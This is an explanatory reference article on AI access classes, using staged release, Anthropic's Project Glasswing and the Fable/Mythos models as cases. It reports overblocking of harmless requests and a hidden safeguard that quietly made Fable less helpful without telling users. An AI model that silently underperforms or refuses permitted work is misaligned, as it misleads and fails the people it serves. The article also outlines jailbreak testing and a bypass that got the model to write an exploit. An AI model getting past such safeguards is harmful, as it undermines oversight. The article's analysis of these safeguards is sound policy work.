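# Access classes for AI capabilities: how the rules for one model change with who may use it

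## What an access class is, and why it can decide whether a model may be used

An access class is a group of users of an AI model, together with the version they get and the conditions of their access. One developer can run several classes for the same model at once. Its own staff may work with a version that has no filters, a few chosen companies may use the model to test the security of their networks, and the public may get it with some abilities blocked, or not at all. A model may be safe enough to release to one class but not to another, because the harm it does depends partly on who has it, what they want it for and whether anyone monitors their use.

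A change in where and how a model runs can alter its risk considerably even if its abilities stay the same, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. An ability can be safely below a danger threshold while the developer keeps the model on its own servers, then cross that threshold once anyone may download the model.

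Six access classes are common. The internal class is the developer's own staff. The research-only class includes outside evaluators, academics and other scientists. Partners are organisations that the developer picks by name, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing. Enterprise customers buy access under contract, sometimes after an identity check. Government agencies are a separate class because they can make rules for models as well as buy them. The public class is everyone who can open an account or download a file. These classes are loosely defined, and a bank may be an enterprise customer for one model and a partner for another.

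### The terms

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently it performs them, in specific conditions. A dual-use capability can be used for both protective and harmful purposes. The standard example is finding flaws in software, which takes the same work whether the person looking is a defender who will repair the flaw or an attacker who will use it to break in.

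A model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs such as text, images or predictions. Its weights are the numbers that training has adjusted and that largely determine the output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and the necessary hardware can run the model without the developer. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. For large models, the hardware is expensive enough to be an obstacle. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the chips needed to run Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, at $200,000 or more before the cost of servers.

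Under hosted access, the model stays on the developer's or a cloud provider's servers, and users send it requests through a web page or a programming interface (API). The host can put other software between the user and the model, such as a safeguard classifier, which screens requests and answers and can flag, block or reroute them. Early filters were crude. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) reports that OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 would not generate a picture of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. Early filters were also easy to remove from any model that ran on the user's own machine. In early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, users only had to delete a few lines of code.

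Data retention means that the provider stores prompts and answers. These records let the provider notice misuse that shows only across many requests, or trace it afterward. A customer with trade secrets or patient files may not want prompts and answers stored, and some providers offer to keep none, an option called zero data retention. A classifier can still check each request as it comes in, but nobody can review the prompts and answers later.

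### From staged release to structured access

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a smaller version with 117 million. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) attributes this decision to concern that people would use the full model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text in bulk. In May the company released a version with 345 million parameters to the public and shared the two largest versions with partners in the AI and security communities. It called this procedure staged release, in which a family of models comes out gradually so that there is time to study the effects of each stage. For some months GPT-2 therefore had two access classes, the public and partners, with different versions available to each.

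That November OpenAI published the largest version too. OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", although a team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that further training on a small body of text (fine-tuning) could make GPT-2 write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI conceded that it could not know of every threat, and that determined people could build such a model themselves. The episode is limited evidence about staged release, because the model was weak by later standards and publishers cannot easily detect misuse once weights are public.

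In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) treats GPT-2 as an example of the wrong method. OpenAI controlled which information it released, but Shevlane argues that no amount of information about a dual-use tool is enough for the good uses and too little for the bad ones. A smaller model, for instance, is worse at most things. The developer also cannot take back what it has released, and recipients can pass it on. Shevlane's clearest example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose makers worried about offensive output and so published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users either could not generate text with it or found substitute code online and had a fully working model.

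His alternative, structured access, gives people limited use of a model without handing it over. It needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or rebuilding the system to escape the use controls, since a system built only for good ends can be reworked for bad ones. Both are far easier to enforce on hosted models. His early example was OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved users reached through an API from 2020, and he already suggested that a developer could offer different tiers of access to different types of user.

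One objection is that this gives power to developers, who also have something to sell. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access. He adds that free distribution is only weakly democratic, because it lets each user do as they like with the technology but gives them no say over what others do with it. He correctly shows that open release is not collective control, but neither is access controlled by a company, so his answer to the objection depends on whether an outside body actually takes over the rules.

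Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, describes six levels of access rather than just open and closed: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, API access, downloadable, and fully open, which includes the training data and all other components. As access becomes more open, outside audit and research get easier but control gets harder. A developer can also choose whether access is public or gated (open to selected users only). Even a downloadable model can be gated, but the restriction is hard to enforce because people share files. The makers of Stable Diffusion began with hosted access and planned to publish the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

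This kind of gradient mainly ranks what the developer hands over. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, come closer to the idea of an access class by asking which groups should have which styles of access (sampling outputs, inspecting, fine-tuning, modifying) to which parts of a model. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, separate how capable a system may become from who may obtain it, and want regulators rather than developers to decide who may obtain it.

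### Five conditions for comparing classes

Two access classes can have the same model and still differ in almost everything else that matters. This reference compares them using its own grid of five conditions, which is not a legal standard. A class with a clear answer for all five may still be unlawful or unwise.

- *Authority* is who decides that a person or organisation may have access, and by what right. In June 2026 OpenAI limited its model GPT-5.6 Sol to customers whom the Trump administration had approved, according to O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*; before that summer, as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) recounts, the companies had made such choices themselves.
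- *Purpose* is the uses for which the class has access. OpenAI's early rules for GPT-3, which Shevlane describes, allowed extracting keywords from a passage, forbade spam and left social media posts to case-by-case review.
- *Witness* is whoever can see and record how people use the model. OpenAI could monitor the prompts that application builders sent to GPT-3; nobody can do that for a model running on a stranger's own computer.
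- *Liability* is who answers, in contract or in law, for harm done through the access. A partner can accept that duty in its contract, whereas accountability thins out, as Toh and Jain observe, each time someone alters an open-weight model and uploads the result.
- *Revocation* is the withdrawal of access after someone has given it, and whether that is technically possible. Anthropic took its hosted models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline days after unveiling them, O'Brien reports, to comply with a government directive.

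The conditions depend on one another. Without a witness, it is hard to prove who did the harm, so liability weakens, and whoever has the authority to revoke access will seldom learn of a reason to do so. Publishing weights is the starkest case. The developer exercises its authority once, on the day of release, and afterwards cannot see how the model is used or stop its use. Tse and colleagues count at least four kinds of actor who then get the model at the same time, from ordinary users with off-the-shelf bypass tools to organisations with the resources of a developer, and no mechanism remains to admit some and exclude others.

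### The arithmetic of access

Restricting a capability prevents some misuse and some good use, and Anderljung and Hazell call the balance between them the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They think restrictions on capabilities often do badly on it, and justify them only where other measures fall short, the potential harm is high and a targeted restriction exists. Solaiman and colleagues make the related observation that as more people can reach a system, both the number who benefit and the number of potential attackers go up. A rough formula brings these together:

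Net value of a class = (users × benefit per user) − (users × chance of misuse × chance it goes undetected × harm)

Every figure in the following example is invented. The model and the harm done by one successful misuse are the same in both columns.

| | Public | Partners |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000,000 people | 50 organisations |
| Benefit per user | $1,000 | $5 million |
| Total benefit | $1 billion | $250 million |
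| Chance that a user misuses the model | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that misuse goes undetected | one half | one fifth |
| Harm per undetected misuse | $500 million | $500 million |
| Expected harm | $2.5 billion | $5 million |
| Net value | −$1.5 billion | +$245 million |

Among a million members of the public, ten misuse the model and five of them go undetected, causing $2.5 billion in damage against a benefit of $1 billion. Among the 50 partners, the expected number of undetected misuses is 0.01, which means about a 1% chance of losing $500 million and a near certainty of gaining $250 million. The model is therefore unacceptable for the public but clearly worth having for the partners.

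On these figures, the partner class produces a net gain because each partner gets five thousand times as much benefit from the model as a member of the public. Each partner is also forty times as dangerous, with an expected harm of $100,000 compared with $2,500 for a member of the public, because an organisation has many employees and any of them may misuse the model. Having fewer users doesn't by itself turn a loss into a gain, since the number of users multiplies both the benefit and the harm. Cutting the public class to 10,000 people picked at random would still leave a loss of $15 million. However, Solaiman and colleagues expect the size of the user base to affect a provider's ability to manage risk. If so, the chance of detection may depend on how many people there are to watch.

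A developer therefore has to change one of the other terms. Vetting lowers the chance of misuse, limiting access to certain purposes can raise the benefit per user, and better monitoring detects more misuse. If only a fifth of public misuse went undetected, as with the partners, the public class would break exactly even. It would also break even if a safeguard classifier blocked enough of the dangerous capability to cut the harm of each misuse from $500 million to $200 million. So a public class can become acceptable without changing the weights, provided the model stays hosted.

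Detection counts only if it comes in time to prevent the harm, so a log that someone reads a month later doesn't count, though it may help a prosecutor. Harm should mean what Bengio and colleagues call marginal risk, the increase over what existing models and other technologies already make possible. OpenAI reasoned this way in May 2019, when one reason it gave for publishing the 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2 was that many others could already train a similar model. A restriction that makes sense at first can therefore achieve little a year later, once an equally capable open-weight model has been released.

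### Leaks

All this assumes that only partners can get access to the model. Suppose instead that it may leak, and that a leak brings all the harm of public release, $2.5 billion, and none of the benefit. The partner class then has a net value of $245 million minus the probability of a leak times $2.5 billion, which falls to zero at a probability of 9.8%. At that level, the expected harm from leaks is about fifty times the harm from misuse by partners. A developer in this position should worry more about the security of its partners' passwords and servers than about their honesty.

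The 10% is only as reliable as the figures behind it, and it could be too high or too low. The developer can't see how leaked weights are used. If all misuse went undetected instead of half, the harm would double to $5 billion and the tolerable risk of a leak would fall to about 5%. On the other hand, few people can run a very large model, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. They add that this protection can weaken if a professional team strips out the safeguards and uploads the result for ordinary users to download and run. The formula doesn't account for one user enabling others in this way, because it treats each user's misuse as a separate event.

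The consequences of a leak also depend on what is leaked. A stolen password gives the thief hosted access, which the provider can cut off when it notices, but the provider cannot take back stolen weights.

### Harm that does not depend on the users

The formula counts only the harm that users intend. Bengio and colleagues distinguish malicious use from malfunctions, which include unreliable output and loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Errors from unreliable output grow roughly with use, so the formula could include them as additional harm per user. Loss of control is different because a single copy running inside one company might be enough to cause it, and vetting the staff would not prevent it.

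The fix is to subtract a fixed sum for the expected harm that the model itself causes, however many people use it. In the invented example, any sum above $245 million makes the partner class's net benefit negative. The deduction matters most for the smallest classes, and for models used internally this harm may be nearly all of the risk. Counting it reverses the usual ranking, in which keeping a model in-house looks cautious because only misuse is considered.

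There is little evidence on whether restricting access reduces the risk of loss of control. Tse and colleagues leave this risk out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse than keeping them private, which suggests that restricting access would not reduce it much. Toh and Jain's tiers of access include a capability ceiling above which nobody should build or deploy a system, even for use only by the developer's own staff. Narrow access may even increase the risk, because fewer outsiders can look for faults. Kembery and colleagues warn that badly judged restrictions could delay safety research while models are still weak enough to study at low risk.

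## Project Glasswing: a model given only to chosen partners

On 7 April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. It gave access to organisations it chose, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable tool. *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch announcement, lists eleven outside partners: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the device and chip makers Apple, Broadcom and NVIDIA; the network and security firms Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and donated $4 million to open-source security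 groups. On 2 June, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries. Many of these members work in power, water, healthcare and communications.

### Why Anthropic held the model back

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working way of using it. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was good at finding vulnerabilities but poor at exploiting them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on flaws in Firefox that Mozilla had already repaired. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The test environment lacked some of the browser's usual defences, so not all of these exploits would have worked against an ordinary user. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*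 (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives Mythos Preview's ability to produce exploits as one of the main reasons for its restricted release.

Carlini and colleagues also report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete exploit the next morning. This matters for the choice of access class because most people had until then lacked the expertise to attempt such attacks. The ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, not from training specifically for this work, and other developers were pursuing the same improvements.

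Outside tests gave broadly similar results. The British government's AI Security Institute built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it expected would take a human about 20 hours. According to its report *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The network had no active defenders, so the institute could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. The research group Epoch AI compared results on about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and also found a major advance in exploit development.

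The evidence was therefore much more specific than OpenAI's had been for GPT-2 in 2019. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Mythos* that OpenAI did not know what GPT-2 would do to the world, whereas Anthropic had already watched its model break into every major operating system and browser.

### The five conditions

Anthropic chose to withhold the model from general release. Its policy on catastrophic risks did not require this, according to the system card, a report on the model's testing and safeguards. Anthropic discussed the model with US officials but selected the partners itself. For the June group, it looked for organisations whose code could lead to catastrophe if attackers broke into it. It estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. These criteria explain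 why a water company might qualify, but not why Anthropic accepted one water company and not another.

The permitted purpose was defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic expected partners to search their own code for flaws and to carry out penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. One partner bank also used the model to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. Because the model's defensive abilities can also be used for attacks, requests alone may not show whether a partner is keeping to the permitted purpose.

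Anthropic also monitored partners' use of the model, using classifiers that sorted risky use into three categories: prohibited uses such as building computer worms, high-risk dual uses such as developing exploits, and ordinary dual uses such as detecting vulnerabilities. The classifiers recorded partners' use but blocked nothing, because blocking exploit development would have stopped much of the work the partners had joined to do. For a general release of a similar model, Anthropic planned to block the first category and most of the second. Partners and future public users could therefore have the same model and the same classifiers, and only the response to an alert would differ.

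Anthropic has outlined the contract terms, which restrict use to cybersecurity and keep its general usage policy in force. The launch and expansion announcements do not specify who would be liable for damages if a partner's employee used the model to attack someone else.

Access was technically simple to revoke because partners never held the weights. They reached the model through Anthropic's interface or through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The June shutdown of the successor model, Mythos 5, showed how quickly such access can end. But a partner that loses access keeps what it has learned, including any list of unrepaired flaws.

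### Flaws found and flaws fixed

By 22 May the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, according to an Anthropic update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high- or critical-severity. In October Anthropic reported at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities from April to July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). That figure came from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic expects the true total to be at least five times higher.

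Neither total comes with a count of repairs, only examples. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model, and a Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times the usual number of patches. These examples suggest that large firms with their own engineers can keep up with repairs, though Anthropic chose which ones to publish.

The public record is better for a separate effort in which Anthropic itself scans open-source software, whose code anyone may read and volunteers often maintain. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* gives counts of reports and patches for 22 May (Coopersmith, 2026) and 2 November (Anthropic, 2026). The counts cover all severities and include vulnerabilities found by other Claude models.

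| Anthropic's open-source scan | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects receiving reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reported | 6% | 12% |

In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers normally get before details become public, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the model was adding work to an already overloaded system. The first reason is now much weaker. Even if all 629 patches were for the 1,596 flaws reported by May, about 60% of those flaws would have had no known fix more than five months later. The share may be somewhat lower, because Anthropic later removed duplicates from its counts.

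The security company VulnCheck judges the project more harshly. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes out of 37,966 findings. Both numbers are real, but the ratio is misleading. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, traces the 217 to a status label in Anthropic's ledger, whereas maintainers have since released fixes for 629 reported flaws. The 37,966 includes every candidate, most of which no human has checked and no maintainer has received. VulnCheck also treats a sharp rise in duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the flaws first, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that Anthropic's own scan had found twice.

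VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and KIberblick runs a small scanning service, so both have a stake in the subject. But they agree about the burden on maintainers, and Anthropic's own figures support them.

### The head-start argument

The case for Glasswing is that giving the model to defenders first lets them repair the most important systems before everyone else has the same ability. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to favour defenders eventually, because software developers will use them to remove flaws before releasing code. Until then, attackers might gain more, particularly if AI developers release such models carelessly. Carlini and colleagues compare the model to fuzzers, programs that feed software random input to make it crash. Security experts once feared that fuzzers would help attackers, and they did, but fuzzers are now a standard tool of defence.

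How much this helps depends on how long the head start lasts and how much defenders can repair in that time. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, which was about right. By late 2026, the comparison table for Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* showed OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber at 61% on a test of simulated attacks. Mythos 5.1, a successor to Mythos Preview, scored 61.7%, although the two companies used different tasks.

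Anthropic said that repairing a high- or critical-severity bug in open-source code takes two weeks on average. The longer delay comes from the backlog of candidate flaws awaiting review. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates, about one in six, and Anthropic calls this human review the step that limits its pace. A patch also protects only the users who install it, and once it is public, an attacker can study it to find the flaw it fixes.

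The head start is therefore most useful to organisations that own their code and employ people to fix it. Anthropic's May update reports that business customers using Claude Security, a scanning tool that then ran on the publicly available model Opus 4.7, had patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, while the open-source scan had led to 97 known patches. Anthropic attributes the difference to the businesses fixing their own code. This supports its view that finding flaws is no longer the main difficulty, but it also weakens the case for restricting the model, because defenders with enough engineers could already find and fix many flaws with a public one.

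VulnCheck adds that attackers have used only two of the 442 catalogued vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, and doubts that the model was ever that dangerous. The figure can't settle this, because attacks could be rare either because the danger was exaggerated or because defenders repaired the flaws in time.

### Who was left out

Anthropic, a private company, decided which organisations would be protected first, and its choices had commercial value. All eleven launch partners are based in the United States, and three of them also sell access to Anthropic's models through their clouds. Anthropic said at the launch that an independent body bringing together companies and governments might take over such work in the medium term. In October it moved Glasswing members into the top tier of its own verification programme, so it kept the authority to decide who gets access.

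The June expansion only partly addressed the concerns of countries outside the project. According to Techzine, the Financial Times reported that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had also received access. Anthropic says it intends to expand access much further abroad, though it also presents the project as a reason for the US and its allies to keep their lead in AI. Countries without a partner still benefit when Microsoft or the Linux developers repair software used worldwide, but they get no such help with a payment system or hospital database used only in their own country.

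Small maintainers could apply for access through a separate programme, but many first encountered the model through reports that they had to check. Some asked Anthropic to slow down. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received five supposedly confirmed findings in May. According to KIberblick, hours of checking left one low-severity flaw. VulnCheck found that, of 34 later reports that curl published, the project had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet decided on nine.

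curl may not be typical. The outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings that they reviewed. But Anthropic had sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without that review, in many cases because the maintainers had asked for them unchecked. Nearly two thirds of the reports therefore came with no independent assurance that the flaw was real, and the work of establishing it fell to the people with the least time.

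Anthropic accepts that patching is the bottleneck. In August it responded by setting aside $35 million in credits for open-source security, which The Next Web (2026) reports will fund patching, tools to automate it, and designs that rule out whole classes of attack. It also began running Claude Security on Mythos 5, so customers could get findings and suggested fixes but, according to SecurityWeek, no direct access to the model. Both measures help, but the credits buy more work by AI models, and a person still has to review and approve each patch that Claude Security suggests.

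### Leakage

Two weeks after the launch, Bloomberg reported that people outside the project had gained access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's environment. It had found no evidence that its core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. According to Bloomberg's account, as summarised by Fortune (2026) on 23 April, a small group had used the model continuously since its release, had not used it for cyberattacks, and still had access.

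If that account is correct, the group gained unauthorized access on the partner class's first day. Monitoring either missed the group or did not lead anyone to cut it off for about two weeks, which is a serious weakness in a class whose classifiers blocked nothing. The harm was probably small, because the group had hosted access, which Anthropic could withdraw, and there is no report that anyone took the weights. Such a leak is far less harmful than the one in the invented example above, but it may also be much more likely than the 10% or so that was tolerable in that example.

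Anthropic had set security requirements for its partners, but the access it was investigating reportedly ran through a company that worked for Anthropic. A developer that considers only its named partners when vetting access will underestimate how many people could leak a model.

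## Claude Fable and open-weight models: release to the public

On 9 June 2026, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview for chosen partners only, Anthropic released a model of the same class to anyone with an account. The Glasswing partners received it as Claude Mythos 5 and the public as Claude Fable 5. Anthropic describes the two as one underlying model with different safeguards. They cost the same, and Fable performs about as well as Mythos in sessions where no safeguard activates.

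Mythos users therefore get the same model as Fable users, but are exempt from some of the filters. This makes the pair the clearest case of one model in two access classes. The two differ in software that runs on Anthropic's servers, so anyone who stole Fable's weights would also have Mythos. Anthropic kept the arrangement for versions 5.1, released on 1 September, and 5.2, released on 9 November. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

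### From request to answer

Safeguard classifiers check every request to Fable for offensive cybersecurity, risky biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a rival. They also check for a narrow set of tasks in building frontier language models, such as designing AI chips. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web pages and its memory of earlier conversations. An innocent question about a web page can therefore trigger a block if the page describes an attack. This may be why Fable refused even to read a blog post, a complaint SC Media reports from Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive research at IBM's X-Force.

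Fable answers a request unless a classifier fires, either before or during the answer, in which case Fable stops. In Anthropic's own apps, the request then goes to a weaker model, currently Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology and chemistry. The user sees a notice, and a label on the answer shows which model wrote it. Opus has its own safeguards and may also refuse. The conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back, which may cause another block because the original request is still in the conversation. Software developers who use Fable through the API receive only a message that the answer has stopped, unless they set up a handover themselves.

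Anthropic charges for some blocked requests even when Fable has written nothing. It does this in biology, distillation and frontier model development, to disrupt coordinated attacks on the classifiers, but not in cybersecurity, where the classifiers make more mistakes.

A handover is more useful to an honest user than a refusal, and it limits a dishonest one to a model that was already public. That model, Opus 4.8, can still do serious harm. CyberScoop's *Anthropic’s new model is Mythos on a leash* reports that Opus 4.8 averaged about 5 out of 16 on a test of writing exploits, while Mythos Preview averaged nearly 10. Without safeguards, Opus 4.8 could still reproduce almost 80% of known flaws in real open-source projects from a short description. Its safeguards cut that to 1%.

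The classifiers also block many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls these requests a safety margin and gives two reasons for it. A wide margin lets fewer harmful requests through. It also protects against many jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get past the safeguards, because a jailbreak that only just works reaches a task within the margin, which is probably harmless. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The security researcher Matt Suiche found that even asking for "secure code" triggered the classifiers.

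At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. This is an average over all users, and the rate may vary widely by profession, from novelists who never trigger a classifier to security engineers who trigger one every day. The safeguards can also interfere with work unrelated to security. paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, points out that in Anthropic's own results Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Since the two models share their weights, the gap is a fairly direct measure of how much the filters reduce performance on this kind of task.

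When Fable detected an attempt to build a competing frontier model, one of its original safeguards made it less helpful without telling the user or handing over to Opus, according to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepted the visible filters as within Anthropic's rights but considered the hidden one damaging. Anthropic soon apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff", according to Fortune (2026), and made these interventions visible. Users of a hosted model cannot easily check whether they are getting its full ability, so they rely on the provider to tell them.

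### Loosening the filters

Before the launch, outside testers who were offered a reward spent more than 1,000 hours trying to break the classifiers. None found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a range of harmful behaviour, though the British AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Another tester sent Fable harmful requests in single messages, some using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them widely.

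Within days, researchers at Amazon found a narrower bypass. They got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited the flaw. This finding led to the model's withdrawal under a US government order. Anthropic then gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could do it. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding and debugging. If Anthropic's tests are right, the classifier made Fable worse for ordinary programmers to block a capability they could get from other models.

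Since then the changes have mostly gone the other way.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Launch of Fable 5 | Handover in under 5% of sessions; almost all biology blocked |
| 1 July | New cybersecurity classifier | More harmless coding requests flagged |
| 7 August | Retrained biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology handovers |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | Roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users |
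| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 |

Anthropic at first blocked nearly all biology requests because good and bad uses look alike. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. In August the company rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, consulted experts and retrained it. Fable can now explain laboratory results and help doctors with clinical questions. It still hands over requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design, so it is of little use to professional biologists.

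Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) also gives 85% for biology in Fable 5.1, which is probably the August change reported again. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude partly because of the interventions.

The 55% fall comes from early testing in three of Anthropic's products. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, breaks it down into about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks. A user who got the full reduction in cybersecurity blocks from both 5.1 and 5.2 would now see about 16% as many as before. Fewer blocks could mean fewer false alarms or more missed attacks, and the percentage alone isn't enough to tell which. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as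 they were in 5.1.

### Covered Models and 30 days of records

Classifiers check requests as they arrive, but some misuse looks innocent one request at a time. An intruder might ask in one session how to list the machines on a network, in another how to read a password file, and in a third, from a different account, how to move large files without slowing a server. A network administrator might ask all three. Only someone who sees all the requests and how close together they came has reason to suspect a break-in. Stolen passwords pose a similar problem, since the thief looks like the customer until the pattern of use changes.

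Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets out a policy for models whose abilities are a large step up from earlier ones and create more risk if misused. The policy covers all six versions of Fable and Mythos from 5 to 5.2. Anthropic keeps the prompts sent to these models and their answers for at least 30 days, and automated systems search them for signs of misuse. Anthropic then deletes them unless a safety investigation or the law requires otherwise. It has promised not to train models on this data and to log each time a person looks at it.

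The rule applies on every platform, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, and to vetted partners as well as the public. Customers who had zero data retention could keep it only on older models. This was a serious obstacle for banks, hospitals and law firms, many of which must control who sees their information. In effect, the firms with the strictest confidentiality duties lost access to the best public model.

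Some of the objections concerned governments. A White House executive order had just created a voluntary scheme for sharing new models with the US government before release, and Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned that safety monitoring and possible government visibility were now close together. Anthropic told CyberScoop that the retention policy had nothing to do with the order. Whatever the motive, keeping records means a court can demand them.

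Regulated customers had a more practical objection, which Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* identifies as who reviews the data. Their own staff already had clearance to read privileged legal papers or drug-safety reports, but Anthropic's staff did not. Letting Anthropic store such data would also have meant changing contracts and notifying clients.

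On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, designed with more than 100 customers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that a customer can store the records in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems still search a rolling window of those records for attempts to build cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen passwords. Any warning goes to the customer, whose staff investigate, and no Anthropic employee needs to read anything. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reports that by 23 November enterprise customers could keep prompts and answers on their own servers. The Stack notes that the records must still be kept and that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August.

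This works well when the customer is the victim, for example when a thief has its password or an employee is misusing its account. It works less well when the customer is the threat, because the warning then goes to the people it is about. An attacker could also spread the work across accounts at several companies, so that each company stores only part of the pattern. Anthropic's announcement says that detection requires comparing activity across accounts, but does not explain how this would work when each customer holds its own records.

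Until the new system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable with zero data retention for their own internal business. For some weeks or months, a group of large companies could therefore use the model without the records that Anthropic had called necessary in June. The classifiers still ran, and Anthropic could withdraw the exception if someone abused it. The risk may have been small, since these were known companies with much to lose. But the exception suggests that Anthropic treats the 30-day rule more as one safeguard to weigh against others, depending on the customer, than as a fixed safety requirement.

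### Liability to the public

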